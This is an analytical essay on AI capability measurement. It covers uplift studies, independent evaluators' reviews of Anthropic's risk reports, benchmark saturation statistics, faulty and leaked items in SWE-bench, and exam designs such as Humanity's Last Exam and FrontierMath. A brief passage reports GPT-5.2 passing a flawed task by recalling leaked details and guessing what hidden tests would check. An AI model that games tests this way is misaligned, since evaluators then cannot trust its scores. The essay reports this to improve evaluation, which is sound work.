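An uplift study compares what people achieve with a model's help to what they achieve without it. It is more directly relevant to misuse than a benchmark, and the participants do some of the elicitation themselves. An early METR uplift study found no significant gain in software developers' productivity, though METR later found the method less reliable and began considering surveys and observational data.

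The main weakness of uplift studies is that they are slow. One study of biological weapons development took months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the model tested in such a study may be a doubling behind the newest one by the time the study ends. A finding of no uplift can then give a false sense of safety about the model a company is about to release.

Expert judgment is faster, has no maximum score, and can cover parts of a job that no program can grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. This evidence is better than a general opinion survey because the experts are judging finished work. In a survey like Anthropic's, people predict what a model could do across a whole job, and the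 company's own employees have a stake in the answer. Outsiders could reasonably give 16 such answers little weight.

The remaining option is to let outsiders see the company's evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter terms for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

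Deeper access led assessors to disagree with the company about its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. This is some evidence that the assessors were not simply approving what they were shown.

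However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other developers. The public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic, although METR has less to gain from a favorable answer.

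The assessors also measured the pace of research progress rather than a test score. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's July 2026 policy treats the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate as about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could well be above or below the threshold.

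No model can max out a measure of this kind. But the measure detects the acceleration only after it has begun, unless the company forecasts it correctly. By contrast, a low score on a suitably easy test can rule out an ability in advance.

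## Scores near the top: saturation, faulty items and leaked answers

Many public benchmarks are now saturated, like the tests that Opus 4.6 maxed out. The best models' scores on them are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the scores are close together but well below the ceiling.

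A stagnant test may start to separate models again. If the five best models all score about 20 percent on a set of puzzles, a new kind of model could still score far higher. Slides from June 2026 for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example. On a test where all five models score 97 percent, a new model could gain at most 3 percentage points.

Other researchers call a test saturated once models match people. The study rejects that definition because reliable human scores are often missing and because models that all beat the average person can still differ clearly.

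### Measuring how close the top models are

The study turns closeness into a number between 0 and 1. It uses the best score on a benchmark, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of items, n:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between two scores, except that the formula divides by the square root of n instead of n, so a 400-item test counts as if it had 20 items. The researchers did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the ordinary formula the largest tests would hardly ever count as saturated. They class an index of at least 0.7 as high and one between 0.01 and 0.3 as low.

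Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 92 percent. With the reduced sample size, the standard error is 7.8 points, so the three-point gap is 0.39 standard errors and the index is high, at 0.86. With the ordinary sample size, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the gap is 1.72 standard errors and the index is low, at 0.05.

| Best and fifth-best scores | Items | Index with reduced sample size | Index with ordinary sample size |
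|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 92 percent | 100 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 95 and 92 percent | 400 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 95 and 92 percent | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 12 and 10 percent | 400 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

In the 400-item example, the high figure is probably more accurate. If five equally able models took a test and their errors were independent, luck alone would put the highest score about 1.6 standard errors above the lowest on average. A gap of 1.72 is therefore about what you would expect from five models of the same ability, yet by the ordinary formula the test is barely saturated.

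On very large tests, the reduced sample size causes the opposite error, and the index can rate a test as highly saturated even when the scores differ by far more than luck would produce. With 10,000 items and scores of 95 and 93.5 percent, for example, the gap is 4.6 ordinary standard errors, but the index is 0.81, which counts as highly saturated.

The last row of the table shows a different problem. The study uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the index measures only how close the scores are to each other. A new, hard test on which the top five models score between 10 and 12 percent gets an index of 0.96, even though it has most of its headroom left. The researchers acknowledge that high values at low scores reflect a limit of current models, not a solved task. Anyone who uses the index to decide which benchmarks to retire should therefore look at the scores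 as well.

### What the study found in 60 benchmarks

The researchers applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most from developers' own reports or widely cited papers. A team of 23 recorded 14 properties of each, such as age, size, who wrote the items and whether the items were public. By their count, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more.

That count depends heavily on the reduced sample size. With the ordinary sample size, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18 percent) stayed in the same one of the study's five bands. The ordinary sample size can only lower the index, so fewer benchmarks would probably count as saturated. The study is more reliable on which kinds of benchmark are more saturated than on the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are.

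Age and size were the properties most consistently linked to saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula for the index made this result almost inevitable. In the table above, going from 100 items to 10,000 cuts the index from 0.93 to 0.48 without any change in the scores. The lower index does partly reflect a real advantage, because larger tests separate models better.

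Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of about the same age. The study names ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult language tasks, as two that had lasted well. This fits the idea that careful work on difficulty helps a benchmark last, although the groups differed in age, and the researchers treat the finding as tentative.

Surprisingly, benchmarks with public and private test items were about equally saturated, and the researchers advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a single one changes the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The result is also weak evidence against Dean's preference for internal held-out tests, because those tests are meant to prevent leaks and will still saturate if models get better at the task.

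If a sound test is saturated, meaning the best models all score near its ceiling, those models have probably mastered the task. According to the slides, saturation on a flawed benchmark is the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that a question about ability is settled. This may be common, since 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous items or leaks. Those 40 were also older on average, so people had more time to find the problems.

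### The ceiling made by faulty items

If a test's grading rejects correct work on 10 percent of items, a model can legitimately score at most about 90 percent, so a team that tries to raise its model's score from 90 to 95 percent is wasting its time.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults on which scores rose past 80 percent. To create it, software engineers had already reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed the defective ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the test were at fault for the remaining failures.

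OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every issue the engineers reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the grading tests required details that weren't in the task description. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The original programmer had written a new function called "get_annotation", and the grading tests tried to load a function of that name, so a model that solved the problem without one failed immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for extra work that nobody had asked for. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematics library. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three. The other seven tasks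 had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and a model scoring 80.9 percent could improve by at most 2.7 points instead of 19.1.

As models improve, faulty tasks make up more and more of the failures, because models learn to solve the sound tasks and the faulty ones stay unsolved. The following table assumes that models never pass the 82 faulty tasks:

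| Score | Tasks failed | Of these, sound | Of these, faulty | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 425 | 343 | 82 | 19 percent |
| 40 percent | 300 | 218 | 82 | 27 percent |
| 60 percent | 200 | 118 | 82 | 41 percent |
| 75 percent | 125 | 43 | 82 | 66 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 | 18 | 82 | 82 percent |

When a model scores 15 percent, a developer studying its failures to see what it needs to learn will mostly find real weaknesses, but at 80 percent, four in five failures are misleading. This is another reason to start with low scores, besides the room they leave for improvement. It also means that anyone looking for faulty tasks should check the ones strong models fail. Doing this let OpenAI review 138 tasks instead of 500, and more than half of them were faulty.

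The ceiling also makes progress look slower than it is. A rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent of all tasks would be a rise from 89.6 to 96.8 percent of the sound ones. In log-odds, the gain would be about 1.25 instead of 0.35. On this reading, most of the apparent slowdown in those six months came from the test.

Dean's rule that returns diminish at a score of about 95 percent depends on nearly all the items being sound. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, solving 95 percent of the sound ones would give a score of only about 79 percent. A team should estimate the highest achievable score before applying the rule.

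### Leaked answers

The calculation above assumed that models never pass the faulty tasks, but some did. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. A model could pass one of them, from the web framework Django, only by adding a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had introduced a setting of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it.

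This kind of memory matters most near the top of the scale. A model that has seen the published fix can reproduce the arbitrary details that the faulty tests require, while a model that solves the problem independently has to guess them. When most of the remaining failures are faulty tasks, further gains increasingly go to the model that remembers more of the test. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month rise. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so we can't conclude that leaks caused the rise. But the scores alone also can't show whether progress on the sound tasks over those six months was rapid or almost absent.

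OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the published fix and the grading tests, and had it question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 varied its approach to draw out what each model had memorized. One automated judge rated the answers, and for the worst cases another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the task. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number, and Claude quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the original code.

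This is strong evidence that some tasks were in the training data of all three companies, which is unsurprising, since the tasks come from popular public projects. It is weaker evidence about how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks leaked or how many points the leaks added, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may also have been able to work it out. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected real gains in software development. That may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish how much of the increase came from memory.

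Leaked answers raise a low score by many more points than a high one, because a model with a low score has more failures that can become passes. Suppose the answers to a random tenth of a test's items leak, and a model passes all of those items from memory. A score that would have been 90 percent rises to 91, while one that would have been 15 percent rises to 23.5, an apparent improvement of more than half. Developers should therefore worry about leaks from the day a test starts, although Dean mentions them as an explanation for scores of around 95 percent.

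### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder leaks. It later audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the grading tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and inspected the models' failures before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

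The best model scored 80.3 percent, which would have been impossible if 30 percent of the tasks could not be passed. It failed only 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. Their grading tests check too few of the requirements in the description, so an incomplete repair gets full marks. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1 percent. The model may also have guessed or remembered what some of the overly strict tests required.

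Subtracting the percentage of broken tasks from 100 therefore doesn't reliably give a benchmark's maximum score. Some faults lower the score by rejecting good work, while others raise it by accepting bad work. These errors can partly cancel out, so a score can look plausible even when many grades are wrong. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding faults that accept bad work, because it covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail. To find undeserved passes, designers also need to read a sample of successful attempts.

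Both benchmarks took their tasks from the records of public software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change and settle many details in discussion. OpenAI now asks for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Such benchmarks would probably have fewer faults and leaks, but they cost more, and the problems with SWE-bench Verified suggest that careful human review alone doesn't catch everything.

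### What correct answers still reveal

A test may still be useful after the best models score near its ceiling. A score records only whether each answer was right, but testers usually also have the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did on the way to its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examines whether transcripts of correct solutions can show which of two models is more capable.

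The researchers simulated saturation using old results from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they built a saturated test from the easy items, those that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved. They applied item response theory to the harder items, which they used only to measure the new models' actual ability. The task was to predict that ability from correct solutions to the easy items.

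The researchers compared four ways to estimate a new model's ability from its transcripts. The first used simple features such as transcript length, and the second used a numerical summary of the text. The third used a language model to grade each transcript on its own. The fourth, called pairwise judging, used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ability estimates using older models of known ability. The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones, because the study was designed so that a new model's score on the easy items gave no information about its ability.

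For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the baseline had an average squared error of 1.37, and pairwise judging reduced this to 0.26, a 5.3-fold improvement. The other three methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01 and did not reliably beat the baseline. Squaring the errors makes the improvement look larger. After taking square roots, we see that pairwise judging reduced the typical error from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5, or by a little more than half.

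The baseline is also easy to beat. It predicts that new models will match the old average, which is usually too low because new models are usually better than earlier ones. A developer who assumed that progress would continue at its recent pace would presumably beat the baseline without reading any transcripts. The comparison shows that transcripts contain information that the scores don't, but it doesn't show that reading them gives better predictions than extrapolating from a trend.

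The method worked best on tasks where a model acts over many steps. In coding the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were smaller and not statistically significant. Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning, and removing that reasoning at least tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a problem for outside testers, because companies often hide the reasoning of their best models. Even with the reasoning hidden, though, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models that the researchers tried.

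The method failed seriously when they repeated the exercise for early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared in their data. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts only halved the error. The judges had learned what ability looked like in older models, and the new ones solved easy problems in a different style. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested across mathematics and science.

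If two versions of a model come from the same training method and both score 97 percent, a developer can still compare their transcripts, and the comparison may well show which is stronger. Relying on transcripts to decide whether a new kind of model is safe is riskier, because the known failure was an underestimate and happened just when models changed the most.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

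Another reply to the claim that high scores are useless is to require models to answer each question correctly more than once. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 simple questions that most people can answer, many of them about pictures. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, report that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. By Dean's rule, there would be little point in working on a test with scores this high.

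The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4 percent, compared with 97.8 percent of questions answered correctly on single attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent.

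These scores are lower than the single-attempt scores but higher than they would be if errors were independent. If every answer had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). Astra did so for 92.4 percent of families, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of them. If all its errors fell in the 7.6 percent of families that it failed, it would be getting nearly three in ten answers wrong in those families and none wrong elsewhere.

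This matters for people who use models for long jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with such high single-attempt scores can still fail most long jobs if small errors compound. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would fail more than half of 23-step jobs. But if errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step, the kinds of step in a job matter more than the number. The model will complete a 50-step job if it always gets those kinds of step right, but it will often fail a job that includes even one step of a kind it often gets wrong. Repeated attempts on related questions can distinguish these cases, which the single-attempt average can't.

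The strict rule spreads the scores further apart but doesn't make the test more precise. Two models that get each answer right 98 and 96 percent of the time, with independent errors, would score about 72 and 52 percent under the strict rule, so a 2-point gap becomes a 20-point gap. But the strict rule gives only 136 results, one per family, while the simple average uses 2,176. The 20-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors and the 2-point gap is about 3.9, so the simple average is slightly better for a developer who only wants to know which model is better. The strict rule is useful because it measures whether users can count on a model to get a simple thing right every time, which they care about.

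It resembles a regression test in that everyone expects success and every failure is worth investigating. Faulty items are also less of a worry here than in the software benchmarks. The five best models scored 100 percent on a lenient version of the family score, which requires success at least once instead of every time. They seem able to answer nearly all the questions, so most of their failures probably come from inconsistency rather than wrong answer keys.

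The strict scores don't measure failure rates in everyday use, because the designers kept an original question only if a panel of five models, each asked it four times, gave at least one wrong answer. Models presumably do better on ordinary simple questions. People also make mistakes on the exam. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models, even though the designers included an original question only if at least three of four raters got it right. The exam doesn't measure how many people would get 16 in a row.

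The breakdown of errors may be the most useful result for a developer. Errors in perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, including 31 percent from misjudging positions, directions or paths in a picture and 23 percent from miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. To close the gap, a team would probably have to improve how its model perceives images, but a single-attempt score of 97 percent gives it little reason to do so.

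## How designers set a test at the edge of capability

Google DeepMind kept an easy question for Humanity's First Exam only if a panel of models got it wrong at least once. Humanity's Last Exam, an older and much harder test, was built with a stricter version of the same filter. Other designers ask experts to judge difficulty, measure it after models have taken the test, or pick problems that nobody has solved.

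### Keeping only what current models fail

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had the idea after a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Models now score above 90 percent on it, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that describes Humanity's Last Exam.

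The Center built the exam with Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, according to Epoch AI. A question went on to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. Scale AI lists prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. The makers also used models with web search to find and remove questions whose answers were easy to look up. According to Scale Labs, they replaced some of them with questions from a backup pool.

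The best models answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions correctly when the exam came out in January 2025. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Part of that rise may come from the refinement, because when an answer key is wrong, a model gets credit only if it makes the same mistake.

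### Second tries, and the model used as the filter

Some of a model's failures are bad luck, so its score on the questions it failed will usually rise above zero on a second run. Two early runs on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which then had 48 problems, show how large this effect can be. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run and eight different ones in total, so it must have solved four in both runs and two more in each. If Epoch AI had discarded the six solved in the first run, GPT-5 Pro would have solved two of the remaining 42 in the second, or about 5 percent. An equally strong model that happened to solve six of those 42 would have scored three times as high, about 14 percent.

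The model used as the filter is at a disadvantage even when luck plays no part. Take a pool of 1,000 questions and two models that give the same result every time:

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | passes | passes |
| 100 | passes | fails |
| 100 | fails | passes |
| 300 | fails | fails |

Suppose models A and B each score 60 percent on a pool of 1,000 questions. If the designer removes the questions A answers correctly, 400 remain, and A scores zero on them while B scores 25 percent. Filtering with B instead reverses the result. Filtering with both leaves 300 questions, on which both models score zero. A third model that is no better than either, but has different strengths, could then answer some of the 300 and look like a breakthrough.

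The simplest precaution is to filter questions with models that won't appear in the results, or at least to mark the scores of the models used for filtering. Another is to keep only questions that a model fails on every one of several attempts. A question that a model answers correctly 20 percent of the time has an 80 percent chance of being kept after one attempt, but only an 11 percent chance after ten. However, this removes the questions that the model sometimes gets right, which are the most informative about it. A designer who can run ten attempts per question would do better to keep those with a pass rate of, say, 10 to 50 percent, and then run the model again to get its official score.

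### How filtering gathers faulty questions

Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and a model fails 98 of the 980 sound ones. It is also marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the keys. A designer who keeps only the questions marked wrong has 118, of which 17 percent are faulty, compared with 2 percent of the original pool.

When designers keep only the questions a model fails, the share of faulty questions grows as models improve, as with SWE-bench Verified, so filtering needs more checking over time. If the model failed only 20 sound questions and the filter also kept 20 faulty ones, half of the remaining questions would be faulty.

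Published reviews of Humanity's Last Exam found fault rates near the 17 percent in the example. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, reported that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers had experts review a similar group of questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. For the public questions as a whole, the makers estimated a rate of about 15 percent. The close match with the example is partly coincidence, because its starting rate of 2 percent is invented and expert disagreement isn't always an error.

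The prizes may have added to the problem. If a contributor writes down a wrong answer by mistake, models that answer correctly are marked wrong and the question looks hard. A reviewer from a neighboring specialty may not notice the error. Scale AI ran a bug bounty until March 2025 to find the less obvious faults.

Very hard questions are also hard to check. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI released a new version a month later, which, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

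Designers can also find faults by looking where they cluster. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was right. Those 63 make up 91 percent of the disputed questions but only 1.2 percent of all the questions.

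Comparing answers across models could probably also help find errors in a harder exam's answer key. Models that don't know an answer will often give different wrong ones, so when models from several companies agree on an answer that differs from the key, a reviewer should check the key first. Agreement is weaker evidence of an error in the key on very hard questions, though, because the models may have learned the same misconception.

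### Tiers of difficulty written by experts

FrontierMath's designers sorted its problems by how hard they are for people. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Because the problems vary so much in difficulty, the test can measure progress on the easier ones while models still have room to improve on Tier 4.

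Models' scores on FrontierMath rose quickly. o1-mini solved 2 percent of the easier problems (Tiers 1 to 3), according to the scores Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 50 percent of those tiers and 38 percent of Tier 4. The best score on Tier 4 has since reached 100 percent.

GPT-5.4 Pro's two scores are surprisingly close. They are 0.5 apart in log-odds, less than the gap between 10 and 20 percent. Errors in the old version partly explain this. If a third of the problems in each group were impossible to pass, the model solved about 75 percent of the sound problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 57 percent of those in Tier 4, a gap of 0.8. Even so, the step from graduate exercises to research mathematics was smaller for the model than one would expect from the labels. Designers therefore have to test models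 to learn which problems are hard for them, rather than rely on experts' knowledge of what people find hard.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see all 290 problems then in Tiers 1 to 3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest so it could check whether OpenAI's models did better on problems whose solutions the company had. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52 percent on those problems and 42 percent on the held-out set. On Tier 4, it scored 25 percent on the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent on the held-out set. Neither difference was statistically significant. Tier 4 had only 20 held-out problems, so each one changed the held-out score by 5 points, and the comparison could reveal only a very large advantage.

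The corrected dataset has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Once a model gets a perfect score on Tier 4, the tier can't measure further progress. A perfect score is also good evidence that the remaining answer keys are right, since a model would be very unlikely to match 43 research-level answers if several of them were wrong.

### Measuring difficulty afterwards

Designers at Meta estimated the difficulty of the 820 problems in their GIM benchmark from the results of models that had taken the test. They wanted problems that require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. In one problem, a historian presents a letter dated October 4, 1955, and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, and ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the right answer is that the meeting probably never happened.

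Patel and colleagues ran 53 combinations of model and reasoning effort on the problems, then used item response theory to estimate each problem's difficulty and discrimination. This prevents one model's unusually poor results from deciding whether a problem stays in, and avoids putting a model at a disadvantage because it served as the filter. To check this, the researchers removed each of 47 combinations in turn, re-estimated the problems from the other 46, and scored the removed one again. Its estimated ability never moved by more than 0.063 units, on a leaderboard that spans about 3 units.

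The strongest model got full marks on every attempt for only about 39 percent of the problems. The leaderboard, published in August 2026, covers 22 models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models would probably score higher.

Patel and colleagues also argue that GIM is far from saturated because many of its problems have an estimated difficulty above the strongest model's ability, which is about 1.6. One problem in twenty has a difficulty above 10.3. But under their formula, a high difficulty doesn't always mean that a problem needs a more able model. If every model averages about 12 percent on a problem, and stronger models do hardly better than weaker ones (a discrimination of 0.2), the formula puts the problem's difficulty about 10 units above the models' ability. Such a problem might be extremely hard, or its grading might be faulty. The 39 percent figure is better evidence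 that models still have room to improve on GIM.

Difficulty estimates also show where a benchmark has too few items. BenchFill, a method from Sun and colleagues, rewrites existing items to a target difficulty inside one of these gaps. Adding three such items to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21 to 39 percent. The reduction could not have exceeded 50 percent, because three new items split the three gaps into at most six pieces, and the three largest pieces always contain at least half the total width.

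That is decent performance, but the benefit is limited. If one number describes a model's ability reasonably well, gaps of this size hide very little progress. BenchFill also works only within the range of difficulty that a benchmark already covers, so it doesn't help a developer whose model can solve the hardest items and who needs harder ones.

### Hard subsets of older tests

A designer can also keep an aging test useful by removing its easy items. CritPt is a set of research-level physics questions. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The best model then scored 11.6 percent. By October, seven leading models had solved 30 of the revised version's 70 questions on all five attempts. Version 5 of the index therefore uses only the other 40, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 percent.

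If both models would pass the 30 easy questions every time, their scores on all 70 would be about 84 and 78 percent. Using only the hard subset widens the gap from 6 points to 11, but the difference is still 4.4 questions. With only 40 questions, 11 points is about one standard error if the two scores are independent, so the subset makes the models look further apart without providing more evidence of a difference. The subset does save money, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies five attempts at each question, so testing a model takes 200 attempts instead of 350.

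This filter is much gentler than the one behind Humanity's Last Exam. It keeps a question if any of the seven models fails it once in five attempts, so the models used for filtering keep most of their points and are at little disadvantage. The filter still raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because they are almost certain to survive, but only 1.75-fold (70/40).

The whole index has been reset several times. The Decoder reported that version 4 lowered the top score from 73 to 50 in January 2026. By August it was back to 63, according to Artificial Analysis. In September the company dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it considered the test saturated. Version 5 put the top score at 58.

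Resets make room for progress, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly. A score of 58 on version 5 doesn't mean that models got worse after August. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index to follow models on one continuous scale. Resets also change the gaps between models. The best open-weights model, which anyone can download now or will be able to soon, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The gap quadrupled because the tests changed, not because of anything the developers did, though the harder tests may have revealed a difference that the old ones didn't show.

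The new index also shows that testers follow Jeff Dean's rule loosely. On the seven of its nine tests that report a simple percentage, the best scores at launch ranged from 33 percent, on questions about long PDF documents, to 78 percent, on office automation, all above Dean's range of 10 to 30 percent. Those higher scores suit an index meant mainly to compare current models, and weaker models start much lower. On a test of scientific work, most of the open-weights models scored below 10 percent, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent.

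### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematics problems that human experts have tried and failed to solve. It includes only problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. This is possible because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. For instance, if a problem asks for an object with certain properties, the program only has to test whether a proposed object has them.

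When a test uses unsolved problems, leaks are less of a worry because training data can't include an answer that nobody has found. Wrong answer keys can't occur either, although a faulty checking program might accept a false solution. Models and people both start at zero by definition. But a designer can't be sure that a problem has a solution, so models may keep failing for reasons unrelated to their ability.

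AI has already helped with famous problems of this kind. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. A test made of open problems can therefore show progress, but probably not as a smoothly rising percentage. Epoch AI expects each solved problem to be a case study.

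Finding suitable problems is slow. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on the Epoch AI podcast that contributors can work in parallel and that each writes a checking program, sometimes with AI help. The bottleneck is thinking of a problem that is unsolved, reasonably interesting and checkable by a program. He didn't think AI systems were good at finding such problems.

### Giving up one of four conveniences

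Testing models on open problems is one example of a more general approach. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as text-only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in several hours, and made of tasks that experts do better than models. It argues that designers must now give up at least one of these four properties.

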